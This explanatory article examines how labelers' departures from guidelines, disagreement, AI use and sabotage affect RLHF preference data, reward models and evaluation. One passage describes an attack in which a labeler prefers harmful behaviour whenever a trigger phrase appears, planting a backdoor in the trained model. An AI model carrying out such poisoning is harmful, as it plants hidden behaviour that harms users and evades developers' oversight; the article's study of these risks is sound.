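# How human labelers' failures to follow instructions affect AI alignment training and evaluation

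## What are labelers asked to do, and what counts as failing to follow instructions?

In AI alignment, data labeling is the paid work of comparing, rating, classifying or writing model outputs. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers and users intend, and developers train and test models on the labels as evidence of that intention. Labelers (also called annotators, raters or contractors) work from a written guideline that tells them how to judge and how to work. If they judge by a different rule from the one in the guideline, a model trained on their labels can learn that different rule.

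The best-documented case is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's answers, then trained the model on the results. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). AI-generated text has since replaced most of the human-written answers, but a smaller share of the human comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook updated in November 2026, Lambert (2025) writes that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and that benchmarks still need people to write the answer keys. He also lists as an open question whether professional labelers follow their instructions or their own values.

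### What a guideline contains

Companies publish few of their labeling guidelines. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities, which the data buyer and the labeling company agree on before work starts. He notes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders can therefore seldom check a label against the rule the labeler was given.

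In its public guideline for InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers to judge whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave a definition and a list of examples for each. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user asked it badly. A truthful summary adds no details that aren't in the source. Truthfulness and harmlessness normally outrank helpfulness, but labelers should prefer an output that is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task is in a high-stakes domain such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to choose the output they would rather get from a customer assistant, and beyond that to use their best judgment.

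Compliance with some of these instructions is easy to check. A labeler who ranks a summary with invented details above an equally useful faithful one has broken a rule. But the instructions set no threshold for "slightly less truthful", so two careful labelers can disagree about which responses qualify.

OpenAI also changed its guideline between training and evaluation. It told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same label on the same two outputs could follow one version and violate the other. The instructions for a separate task were also inconsistent. Labelers rated how toxic a text was and how naturally it continued a given opening. OpenAI introduced both ratings as running from 0 to 2, but then defined 1, 4 and 7 on the continuation scale, with 1 meaning wholly implausible, and later gave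 2 as the score for a plausible continuation. A labeler who gave a good continuation a 2 therefore followed one passage and contradicted another.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI intended it as a guideline for researchers and labelers creating RLHF data, though at publication it had not yet used the document in that form. It contains broad objectives (such as benefiting humanity), rules that users cannot override (such as not giving instructions for making biological weapons), and defaults that users can override (such as keeping refusals to a sentence).

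Parts of the document give labelers a complete ranking. When a question is at the limit of the model's knowledge, the order from best to worst is: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. For length, the document gives reasons to prefer longer responses and reasons to prefer shorter ones, but no weights. OpenAI acknowledged that the objectives rank two possible responses only in some clear-cut cases. Lambert points out that outsiders don't know how the document translates into the instructions labelers receive.

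### One item through the pipeline

In an invented example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. Response A says yes, suggests a dose and wishes the user well. Response B explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some tablets, strain the kidneys, and recommends asking a pharmacist. Under InstructGPT's final guideline, truthfulness comes first in high-stakes domains such as medicine, so the labeler should easily choose B. The two responses and the labeler's choice form a preference pair.

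InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all the pairs it contained, from 6 pairs for four responses to 36 for nine. One careless ranking could therefore add up to 36 doubtful pairs to the data. Other projects ask labelers how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points. According to Lambert, developers have often reduced these ratings to a choice of A or B before training, which removes any record of how unsure the labeler was.

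Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to put out a single score, r, for a response. The standard recipe rests on a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance that a labeler prefers A depends only on the difference between A's score and B's, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, and 88% when A is two points ahead.

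Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across all the pairs. Suppose the reward model already scores the pharmacist response (B) two points above the cheerful one (A). A label for B adds a loss of 0.13, while a label for A, from someone who never read to the end of B, adds 2.13, and the next update raises A's score relative to B's. The formula allows for some noise, since it gives the lower-scoring response a 12% chance of winning, but it has no term for why a labeler chose a response. Mathematical models of labeling error are meant to add one.

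The last step is to train the policy, the model that users will eventually talk to. The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. The reward model therefore applies whatever it learned from the labelers, right or wrong, to responses that no labeler has seen.

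Labelers' preferences were also the main test of InstructGPT, so a misreading they shared could shape the model and then raise its score. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the first group, but both groups could still share a misreading caused by the guideline itself.

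Human labels have other uses too. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark of whether models know when to apply a user's remembered preferences, had three labelers judge each case under a guideline to create its answer key. Developers train safety classifiers, which flag harmful text, on examples that people have marked safe or unsafe. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, train small classifiers called probes to detect a concept, such as deception, in the model's internal activity. The labeled examples used to train probes often come from people.

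### Violations, gaps and disagreements

A protocol violation is a labeler's departure from a guideline that covers the case. Suppose the guideline for the ibuprofen item tells labelers to check every medical claim in a reference work, to record their verdict from 1 (A much better) to 8 (B much better), and not to use chatbots. Here are five ways to break it:

- Misreading: a labeler takes the scale for a mark out of eight for response A and enters 1, because A is bad. She has just recorded that A is much better.
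- Inattention: it is his two-hundredth item of the day, he loses the thread halfway through B, and he enters 2.
- A shortcut in place of the stated test: she looks nothing up and picks the longer response, because the longer one is usually more careful.
- Forbidden use of AI: he pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its verdict.
- Deliberate wrong answers: a labeler with a grudge against the company picks the more dangerous response on purpose.

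*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that labelers often earn a fee per item, which rewards cutting corners, and that knowledge workers increasingly hand their work to chatbots. It also describes an attack in which a labeler prefers harmful behavior whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the phrase later triggers that behavior in the trained model. It leaves open how feasible this is. Malice may not be typical, however. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers with labeling experience, who more often described good-faith mistakes caused by fatigue or by habits such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords. Interviews with ten researchers in North America are weak evidence of what paid labelers do.

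A labeler who breaks protocol by taking a shortcut or using a chatbot may still choose the correct label. A wrong label also doesn't prove that the labeler broke protocol. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judging summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time, though they may have followed every instruction they had.

An instruction gap is a case that the guideline does not cover or leaves ambiguous, so labelers supply their own rule. If both ibuprofen responses were accurate and one was three times as long, a guideline that ranks responses only by truthfulness would leave the labeler to decide whether the extra length is good. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), an interview study, one expert recalled that labelers had to mark the "relevant" pedestrians in a scene, but the guideline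 never strictly defined the word and labelers applied it differently. Another expert complained of guidelines 140 pages long. Guidelines of that length blur the line between a gap and a violation. If nobody can be expected to remember a rule on page 112, calling a failure to follow it a violation is technically correct but not very useful.

Disagreement is legitimate when the guideline asks for a personal judgment and two people who both follow it judge differently. For example, one labeler may find Response B reassuring while another finds it preachy. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements over preference pairs to prompts with two valid readings, taste in style, refusals, and errors that labelers overlook or weigh differently, so a single dataset can contain all these kinds of disagreement. Causes can also combine, as in the ambiguous texts described in *Beyond Consensus* (2026),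 which people of different backgrounds read in systematically different ways.

Researchers differ in how they classify labeling problems. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) groups inattention and unclear guidelines together as "noise", in contrast to the "signal" of differing beliefs. This is reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but it hides whether the labeler or the guideline was at fault. Harvey and colleagues use "error" for cases where the labeler did not follow instructions and "ambiguity" for cases where the instructions were insufficient. Their other categories are impossibility, where the item lacks the needed information; subjectivity; and identity, where the wrong sort of judge gave the label (for example, an AI in a survey of human preferences).

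How much labelers can legitimately disagree depends on the role the developer wants them to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule any label they think is wrong. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority as representatives of the public, in which case a split vote is a valid result. An instruction like "evaluate whether this output is offensive" fits any of these roles, so a labeler can't tell from it whether to report the company's view, her neighbors' or her own.

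### What agreement can and cannot show

The usual first check is to give the same items to two or more people and count. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges give the same label. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Raw rates flatter lopsided tasks, though, because two people who mark nearly everything "safe" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

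κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labelers agree on 80% of items and each marks 70% of them "safe". If they labeled independently, both would say "safe" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and "unsafe" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. If each labeler instead marks 90% of items "safe" and they still agree on 80%, they never mark the same item "unsafe". Chance agreement rises to 82%, and kappa falls to −0.11.

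You can't tell from either number why two labelers disagree. On a two-way choice, they would agree about 80% of the time in any of three situations. In the first, each slips independently on about 11% of items. In the second, both are careful, but 40% of the items fall into an instruction gap, where each follows their own rule and the two rules give the same answer half the time. In the third, the guideline is clear and neither slips, but their preferences differ on a fifth of the items. The first situation calls for training or replacing labelers, the second calls for rewriting the guideline, and in the third there may be nothing to fix.

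Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers mistakenly treated all low agreement as labeler error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which does not fix an ambiguous guideline. Sometimes, though, the labelers are at fault. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, reports agreement of 0.746 and 0.710 in its first two batches, when the researchers had expected about 0.80. The low agreement did not identify the cause, but it prompted the researchers to read through the labels. From that reading and a mix of labels that did not fit the material, they found that several prolific workers were answering at random or by a fixed pattern without reading the posts. A filter that admitted only workers with approval ratings of at least 98% had not kept them out.

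High agreement is limited evidence that labelers followed the guideline, because they can agree for other reasons. If two labelers both pick the longer response every time, they agree perfectly and neither has applied the guideline. Two labelers who consult the same chatbot can also agree without applying it. Casper and colleagues give a subtler case, in which labelers who have to select text that satisfies certain constraints may all drift toward evasive answers. Keeping only the items on which all three labelers agreed, as *BenchPreS* did, removes many borderline cases but not the items that all three misread in the same way.

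InstructGPT's figures suggest that agreement rates don't reliably show whether labelers followed instructions. All 19 labelers who answered an OpenAI survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they had to do, yet the training labelers disagreed with each other on more than a quarter of comparisons. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%, though screening probably doesn't make people worse at following instructions.

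Finding out why labelers disagreed requires rechecking the items they labeled. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, labelers reviewed their own labels alongside the others' choices and corrected the mistakes they found. They also sorted the disagreements by cause, separating errors from cases where the differing answers were all correct. This was so slow that the team did it for only part of the English data.

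## How often do labelers depart from their instructions?

There is no direct count of how often labelers depart from their instructions. Sorting disagreements by cause, as *ToxiREX* did, takes too long to do routinely, so researchers rely on indirect measures, such as how often labelers agree with the people who wrote their instructions. When labelers compare two options, the best-documented rate of agreement is roughly three in four, which is about as often as the writers agree with each other. It is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement comes from labelers not following the instructions. The most quoted figure, that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong, comes largely from counting disagreements as mistakes.

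### Agreement with the people who wrote the instructions

A labeler who follows a guideline well should usually reach the same judgment as the people who wrote it. OpenAI measured this agreement twice in the early years of RLHF and got very different results.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Labelers chose among four short texts, picking the happiest continuation of a book passage in one task and the best summary of a Reddit post in another. To check the quality afterwards, two of the researchers answered a sample of 100 questions that five labelers had already answered. Two people choosing at random would match 25% of the time.

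Ziegler and colleagues report two conflicting sets of figures for how often researchers agreed with labelers. The main text gives 38% on sentiment and 46% on summaries. An appendix table gives 44% and 38%, and lists 38% and 46% as the rates at which labelers agreed with each other. The table is probably right, because it gives a margin of error for every figure and keeps the different pairings separate. The main text seems to have taken its figures from the wrong row. The difference matters a little because it reverses which task the labelers did better on.

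On either version, labelers agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other, which was 62% of the time on sentiment and 61% on summaries. In the table, labelers judging summaries also agreed with each other (46%) more often than with the researchers (38%). The margins of error are 2 and 5 points, so this difference may be due to chance, but it is what you'd expect if the labelers shared a rule of their own. Ziegler and colleagues did notice that some labelers judged a summary's accuracy by checking whether it copied the post.

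A year later, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) repeated the Reddit task with two summaries at a time instead of four. Labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error were 2 and 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. Both figures come from the subset that researchers had labeled most, which compared summaries written by a single model. Across the whole training set, the team estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time. Individual rates ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%.

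The raw rates from the two years aren't comparable, because matching by chance is easier with only two options. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, puts them on roughly the same scale. The table gives each agreement rate with kappa in brackets, calculated by assuming chance agreement of 25% with four options and 50% with two.

| Task | Labeler with researcher | Researcher with researcher |
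|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2019, one of four | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Reddit summaries, 2019, one of four | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Reddit summaries, 2020, one of two | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |

On summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about as well in 2020 as in 2019, which suggests the task was about as hard. The labelers' agreement rose from roughly a third of the researchers' level to the same level. This correction is crude because it ignores how similar the summaries were in each study, but the calculation alone can't explain such a large increase.

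If the people who wrote a guideline agree with each other on only 73% of comparisons, a labeler who disagrees with one of them on 27% hasn't necessarily broken any rule. The 2020 guideline had an instruction gap, apparently a deliberate one. It listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, but said there were no hard and fast rules for trading one off against another and that labelers would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

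But researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed, so few of their disagreements were differences of taste that discussion couldn't settle. Presumably one person had sometimes missed a detail that the other pointed out, and sometimes one gave way on how much brevity matters compared with coverage. Only missing a detail is an error. Discussion also makes people conform, so 95% probably overestimates how often there was a right answer.

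Most of the later figures measure something else. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues compare with the 73% from 2020, but that earlier figure is for agreement between researchers. Neither figure measures how often InstructGPT's labelers reached the verdict OpenAI wanted.

The labelers for *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for testing reward models, were all students. They agreed with each other on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. The instructions told them to read a list of criteria for each prompt, decide which five mattered most, and then choose a response. Two students could follow those instructions exactly and still judge by different criteria, so the 70% agreement rate is not very surprising and does not by itself show that labelers departed from their instructions.

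*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), an experiment in which people rated the same material as text and as audio, suggests how many raters each item needs for reliable labels. For audio, even moderate reliability took three or four raters per item, and good agreement would make labeling nine times as expensive. In 2020, OpenAI usually collected one label per comparison because it wanted as many comparisons as possible.

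### When one person answers twice

Two labelers may disagree because of carelessness or because their tastes differ. Differences in taste between people can't explain why one labeler gives two different answers to the same question.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that human feedback often doesn't record a real preference. They used two datasets in which people give scores instead of choosing between responses: PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They looked for near-duplicate texts that the same person had scored, using an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They called two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

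By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem isn't confined to a few unreliable people. Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it when hiring.

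Some individual raters were very inconsistent. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. Another gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same correct explanation of the rules for burying a geocache. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, then gave a 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

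The headline rates overstate the problem, however, because many of the pairs contained different responses, which a person can reasonably score differently. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses, and 44 of those also came from the same model. Dividing 44 by 683 wouldn't give a corrected rate, because the 683 also include pairs with different responses.

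The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. Four of those pairs differed in a way that should have changed the score, such as one prompt describing cruelty to a cat more graphically than the other. For the three equivalent pairs, 71% of the scores were within 15 points of each other, 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. About three in ten of these judgments therefore changed substantially with the wording, which is the most useful number in the study, though it rests on three pairs.

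Some of the other figures don't fit together. PRISM's pooled inconsistency rate of 20% and per-person median of 56% can both be right only if a minority of raters supplied most of the consistent pairs, or if the median leaves out people with no inconsistencies. By the definitions given, about 255 of the scores on non-equivalent PluriHarms prompts were 16 to 30 points apart, already more than the 240 inconsistent pairs reported for the whole dataset.

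Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 strictest PRISM cases by hand. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning answers from someone with no opinion to report, and 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, one rater gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. They classed four cases as "measurement artifacts", such as a score of 47 for a response that merely repeated the prompt, and the last as a real but unsettled view.

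Only the four artifacts look like protocol violations, since those raters apparently hadn't read the response. But the sorting depends heavily on a judgment about which topics people can have preferences about. Ghafouri and colleagues decided that nobody could have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, although someone clicking without looking would produce the same scores.

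They list inattention among the objections to their argument. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and scored clear-cut items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of content. The second point has some force, because purely random clicking shouldn't depend on what the item is about. The first is weaker, because an attention check catches people who never read anything, but a careful person who drifts off for two minutes will usually pass.

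When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters were more permissive, so the errors don't simply cancel out. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores 13 points higher than the rest.

The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the group, though the abstract describes them as the shift caused by filtering. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by about 6.6 points. Some of the gap could also come from how the filter works. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a filter for consistency will tend to keep people who rate nearly everything as harmful, including any who never read the prompts. It isn't obvious that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues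 didn't train a reward model on them and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

It is also uncertain how far any of this applies to preference pairs. Scoring consistently on a 100-point scale is harder than consistently picking the better of two responses. Ziegler and colleagues switched from numerical ratings to comparisons partly because people couldn't make fine numerical distinctions consistently. The large preference datasets rarely show the same response to the same person twice, so nobody can run this test on them.

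### Where the 20–40% figure comes from

Papers about training on unreliable labels often begin by stating how unreliable those labels are. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that 20–40% of annotations in commonly used preference datasets contain "labeling errors". It cites *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a training method, which makes the weaker claim that studies have observed "preference noise" at those levels among both human and AI labelers. *ROPO* counts ambiguous preferences as noise, along with incorrect ones.

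Liang and colleagues cite seven papers for the range. One of them, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), by Gao, Alon and Metzler of Google, gives 20–40% in its abstract and supports it with a table of rates from earlier work. Nine of the table's ten entries are for labels from AI systems or reward models. The only entry for people is 19–37%, which Gao and colleagues describe as the share of crowd workers' preferences that are noisy on a benchmark called MT-Bench.

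The original data come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people compared six chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions. Most were graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than ordinary crowd workers. Pairs of them agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner and 63% of the time when ties also counted, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time.

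The only human figure in the table is the rate at which two people disagreed. There was no answer key, and nobody established that either person was wrong. The next entry gives a noise rate of 15–34% for AI labels on the same benchmark, which matches the rates at which GPT-4 disagreed with the human judges. Human votes are therefore treated as correct in this entry, although disagreement between them is counted as noise in the previous one.

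Suppose, though, that every question did have one right answer, and that every disagreement came from an independent slip. Let e be the chance that a person gets an item wrong. With two options, two people disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

A disagreement rate of 19% then implies that the error rate, e, is about 11%. When ties count, there are three options, and if errors fall evenly on the two wrong ones, 37% disagreement implies an e of about 22%. Even if all disagreement comes from error, the error rate is a little over half the disagreement rate in both cases.

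Not every disagreement is a labeler's error, since open-ended questions often have no single best answer. In the MT-Bench study, human judges who had disagreed with GPT-4 were shown its verdict. They called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Perhaps a third of those disagreements were slips or weak preferences, although some judges may have been deferring to the machine.

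An error rate calculated from disagreement can be too low as well as too high. If two labelers make the same mistake, they agree, and the formula misses it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of methods, puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%. That range is closer to the converted figures, but the survey gives it as a rule of thumb without a source.

Measuring labeler error properly requires a right answer that doesn't depend on the labelers. Simulated robot tasks sometimes provide one, through a formula that scores each attempt. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with such a formula on two datasets from a simulated robot task. People preferred the lower-scoring attempt 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other.

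Labelers choosing at random would have been wrong 50% of the time. Carelessness alone is unlikely to produce a 60% error rate, so the labelers were probably judging by something other than the formula, such as how smooth the movement looked. If the instructions didn't explain how the formula scores an attempt, the labelers may have followed them perfectly.

The 20–40% figure shouldn't be used as an error rate, and especially not as the rate at which labelers ignore their instructions. This doesn't mean that preference data is cleaner than people think.

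### Using AI, and answering badly on purpose

Some instructions are about how labelers should work, and what counts as violating these is much clearer. The most common example today is a ban on using AI.

The best-known estimates come from writing tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers to summarize research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognize machine-written text to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up by Veselovsky and others, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the rate at about 30% when workers had no instructions about using language models. Asking workers not to use them and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste,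 cut the rate by about half.

The workers in the 30% group weren't breaking any rule, so the relevant figure for instruction-following is the roughly 15% who apparently kept using chatbots despite measures meant to stop them. That is a lot of people ignoring a simple request. The figure is hard to apply to preference data, though, because a classifier can examine the text of a summary, while a choice between two responses is recorded only as a letter. The data are also from 2023, when chatbots were much less common, so the rate today may well be higher.

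More recent evidence, specifically about AI training work, comes from a September 2026 article on the news site 404 Media, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Cox reported that companies supplying labelers to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI. He spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people, and obtained internal documents. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that, among thousands of workers, "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

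Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models on projects and that it removes anyone it confirms has used them. It is therefore well established that some people break this rule and that some lose their jobs over it.

It is unclear how many people break the rule. "Tons" out of thousands could mean 1% or 20%. Counting dismissals misses everyone who wasn't caught, and it may include people who did nothing wrong, since reviewers rely on signs such as repetitive wording and unusually fast work. Workers who talk to a reporter about losing a job may also not be typical of the workforce.

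A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they tried to sabotage the models by either ignoring the responses and choosing at random or picking the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

One anonymous account, if true, shows that sabotage happens, but not that it is common. Random choices between two responses are wrong half the time. If 2% of a dataset's labels came from people who chose randomly in half their comparisons and deliberately picked the worse response in the rest, 1.5% of all the labels would be wrong. That is small compared with the ordinary disagreement between honest labelers. But the deliberately wrong labels all favor bad responses, so their errors wouldn't cancel out, however many there were.

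The contractor who lost the job over AI use gave a more ordinary explanation, saying they "needed a little boost" in work that brought them no joy and no sense of contributing to society. That complaint raises the question of how much the working conditions are to blame.

### Working conditions

The best evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's two summarization projects. Researchers found the task about equally hard in both, but labelers did far better in the second, after OpenAI had changed almost everything about how they worked.

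Labelers worked under time pressure in a 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues, who wanted to collect labels while a model was training so that people could judge its latest outputs. The researchers asked Scale for very fast turnaround, even for experiments that didn't need it. Scale had to alter its usual quality controls because of the speed and the subjectivity of the task. Ziegler and colleagues later thought that data quality had been the main limit on their results and that collecting labels during training had made the data worse. They planned to allow more time in future.

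The instructions were also vague. A good summary had to be "useful and a good summary in general", state the important points accurately and make sense on its own. A bad one included information that wasn't in the post. Labelers had no guidance on which fault was worst when all four summaries had faults. Ziegler and colleagues admit that the vagueness made it hard for honest people, themselves included, to label consistently, and hard to spot dishonest labelers. They suggest asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary instead, since two people who name different problems may well accept each other's answer.

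The researchers trained the labelers indirectly, through Scale. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, using the instructions and about 100 examples from the researchers. It then trained and tested a larger pool of freelancers on questions where the trusted labelers agreed, and dropped those who did badly. Scale sometimes also checked against the researchers' own labels. But if the trusted group had misunderstood something, a freelancer who understood it correctly could have failed the test.

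For the 2020 project, OpenAI hired and trained its own labelers and paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and researchers sometimes held video calls with individual labelers to discuss disagreements. OpenAI also dismissed the weakest performers, which accounts for part of the improvement. Together these changes made a large difference, but OpenAI made so many at once that there is no way to tell which of them mattered.

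There is little evidence that paying per item causes the harm. The students who labeled *RMB* were paid by the number of items and agreed with each other on 70% of helpfulness comparisons, while OpenAI's hourly labelers agreed on 72% of summary comparisons. The tasks are too different to settle the question, but there is no sign of a dramatic effect.

The effect of fatigue is also not clear-cut. *Same Words, Different Judgments* found that longer rating sessions were more efficient and did not lower the quality of the data. This is evidence against assuming that long sessions produce bad labels, but it is only one experiment and doesn't show that someone can label all day, every day, without getting worse.

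Vague wording in a guideline can do as much damage as a tired labeler, but it's harder to notice, and more breaks or better pay wouldn't fix it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each of them could apply their own meaning consistently enough to pass every repeat test and still not be judging what the developer meant.

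In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that conditions could also matter because stressful or distressing work changes what people prefer. For example, a labeler who has spent weeks reading disturbing material might start to favor responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with five predictions that others could test, and don't claim to have found the effect in any existing model.

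They add the labeler's state, s, to the standard formula for preferences:

P(A preferred to B, in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

The reward model isn't given the labeler's state s, so it learns from the average over all the labelers' states. Suppose that labelers in an ordinary state value A one point above B and so choose A 73% of the time, while labelers under strain value B one point above A and so choose A 27% of the time. If strained labelers supply a fifth of the labels, A will win 64% of the time, and the reward model will score A only 0.57 points above B, with no way to detect that the labels came from two different sets of preferences.

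If moods shifted each labeler's preferences independently, the effect would be much like random error, and more labels would reduce it. But if the job consistently shifts labelers' preferences in the same direction, the average stays shifted no matter how many labels are collected. Labelers under the same strain might also agree with each other, so agreement rates might not reveal the problem.

Psychological strain could plausibly lead labelers to depart from their instructions, but the evidence is indirect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, with little about people who rank ordinary chatbot responses. Strain might affect those people if they also do moderation or safety work, or if the responses they rank are themselves distressing. Testing either idea would require records of what each person had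 read and how long they had been working, which public datasets usually lack.

There is little evidence on whether labelers' preferences drift over time, and it comes from less stressful work. During the 2020 project, OpenAI repeatedly asked labelers to compare the same two kinds of summary and found that their preferences stayed fairly constant. Those labelers were comparing summaries of Reddit posts for an hourly wage, with researchers available to answer questions, so the result doesn't rule out a shift among people who read disturbing material for weeks under deadline.

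## When labelers disagree, who is wrong and who decides?

Two labelers who disagree can both be right if the developer wanted each person's own view, but at least one is wrong if the guideline was meant to produce a single answer. Many guidelines leave it unclear which was intended, and in several documented cases the people who wrote the instructions were at fault. Dataset creators usually settle disagreements by majority vote, which corrects independent mistakes but not a misreading that most labelers share.

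### One rule or everyone's own view

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive guidelines from descriptive ones. Under a prescriptive guideline, every labeler applies the same rule, whatever they think of it. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs labels of this kind. Under a descriptive guideline, labelers report their own views, as in an opinion survey.

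Suppose that 14 of 20 labelers mark a post as hateful and six don't. Under a descriptive guideline, this means 70% of them find the post hateful, and nobody needs correcting. Under a prescriptive guideline, either some labelers misapplied the rule, or the rule doesn't settle the case and its author needs to extend it.

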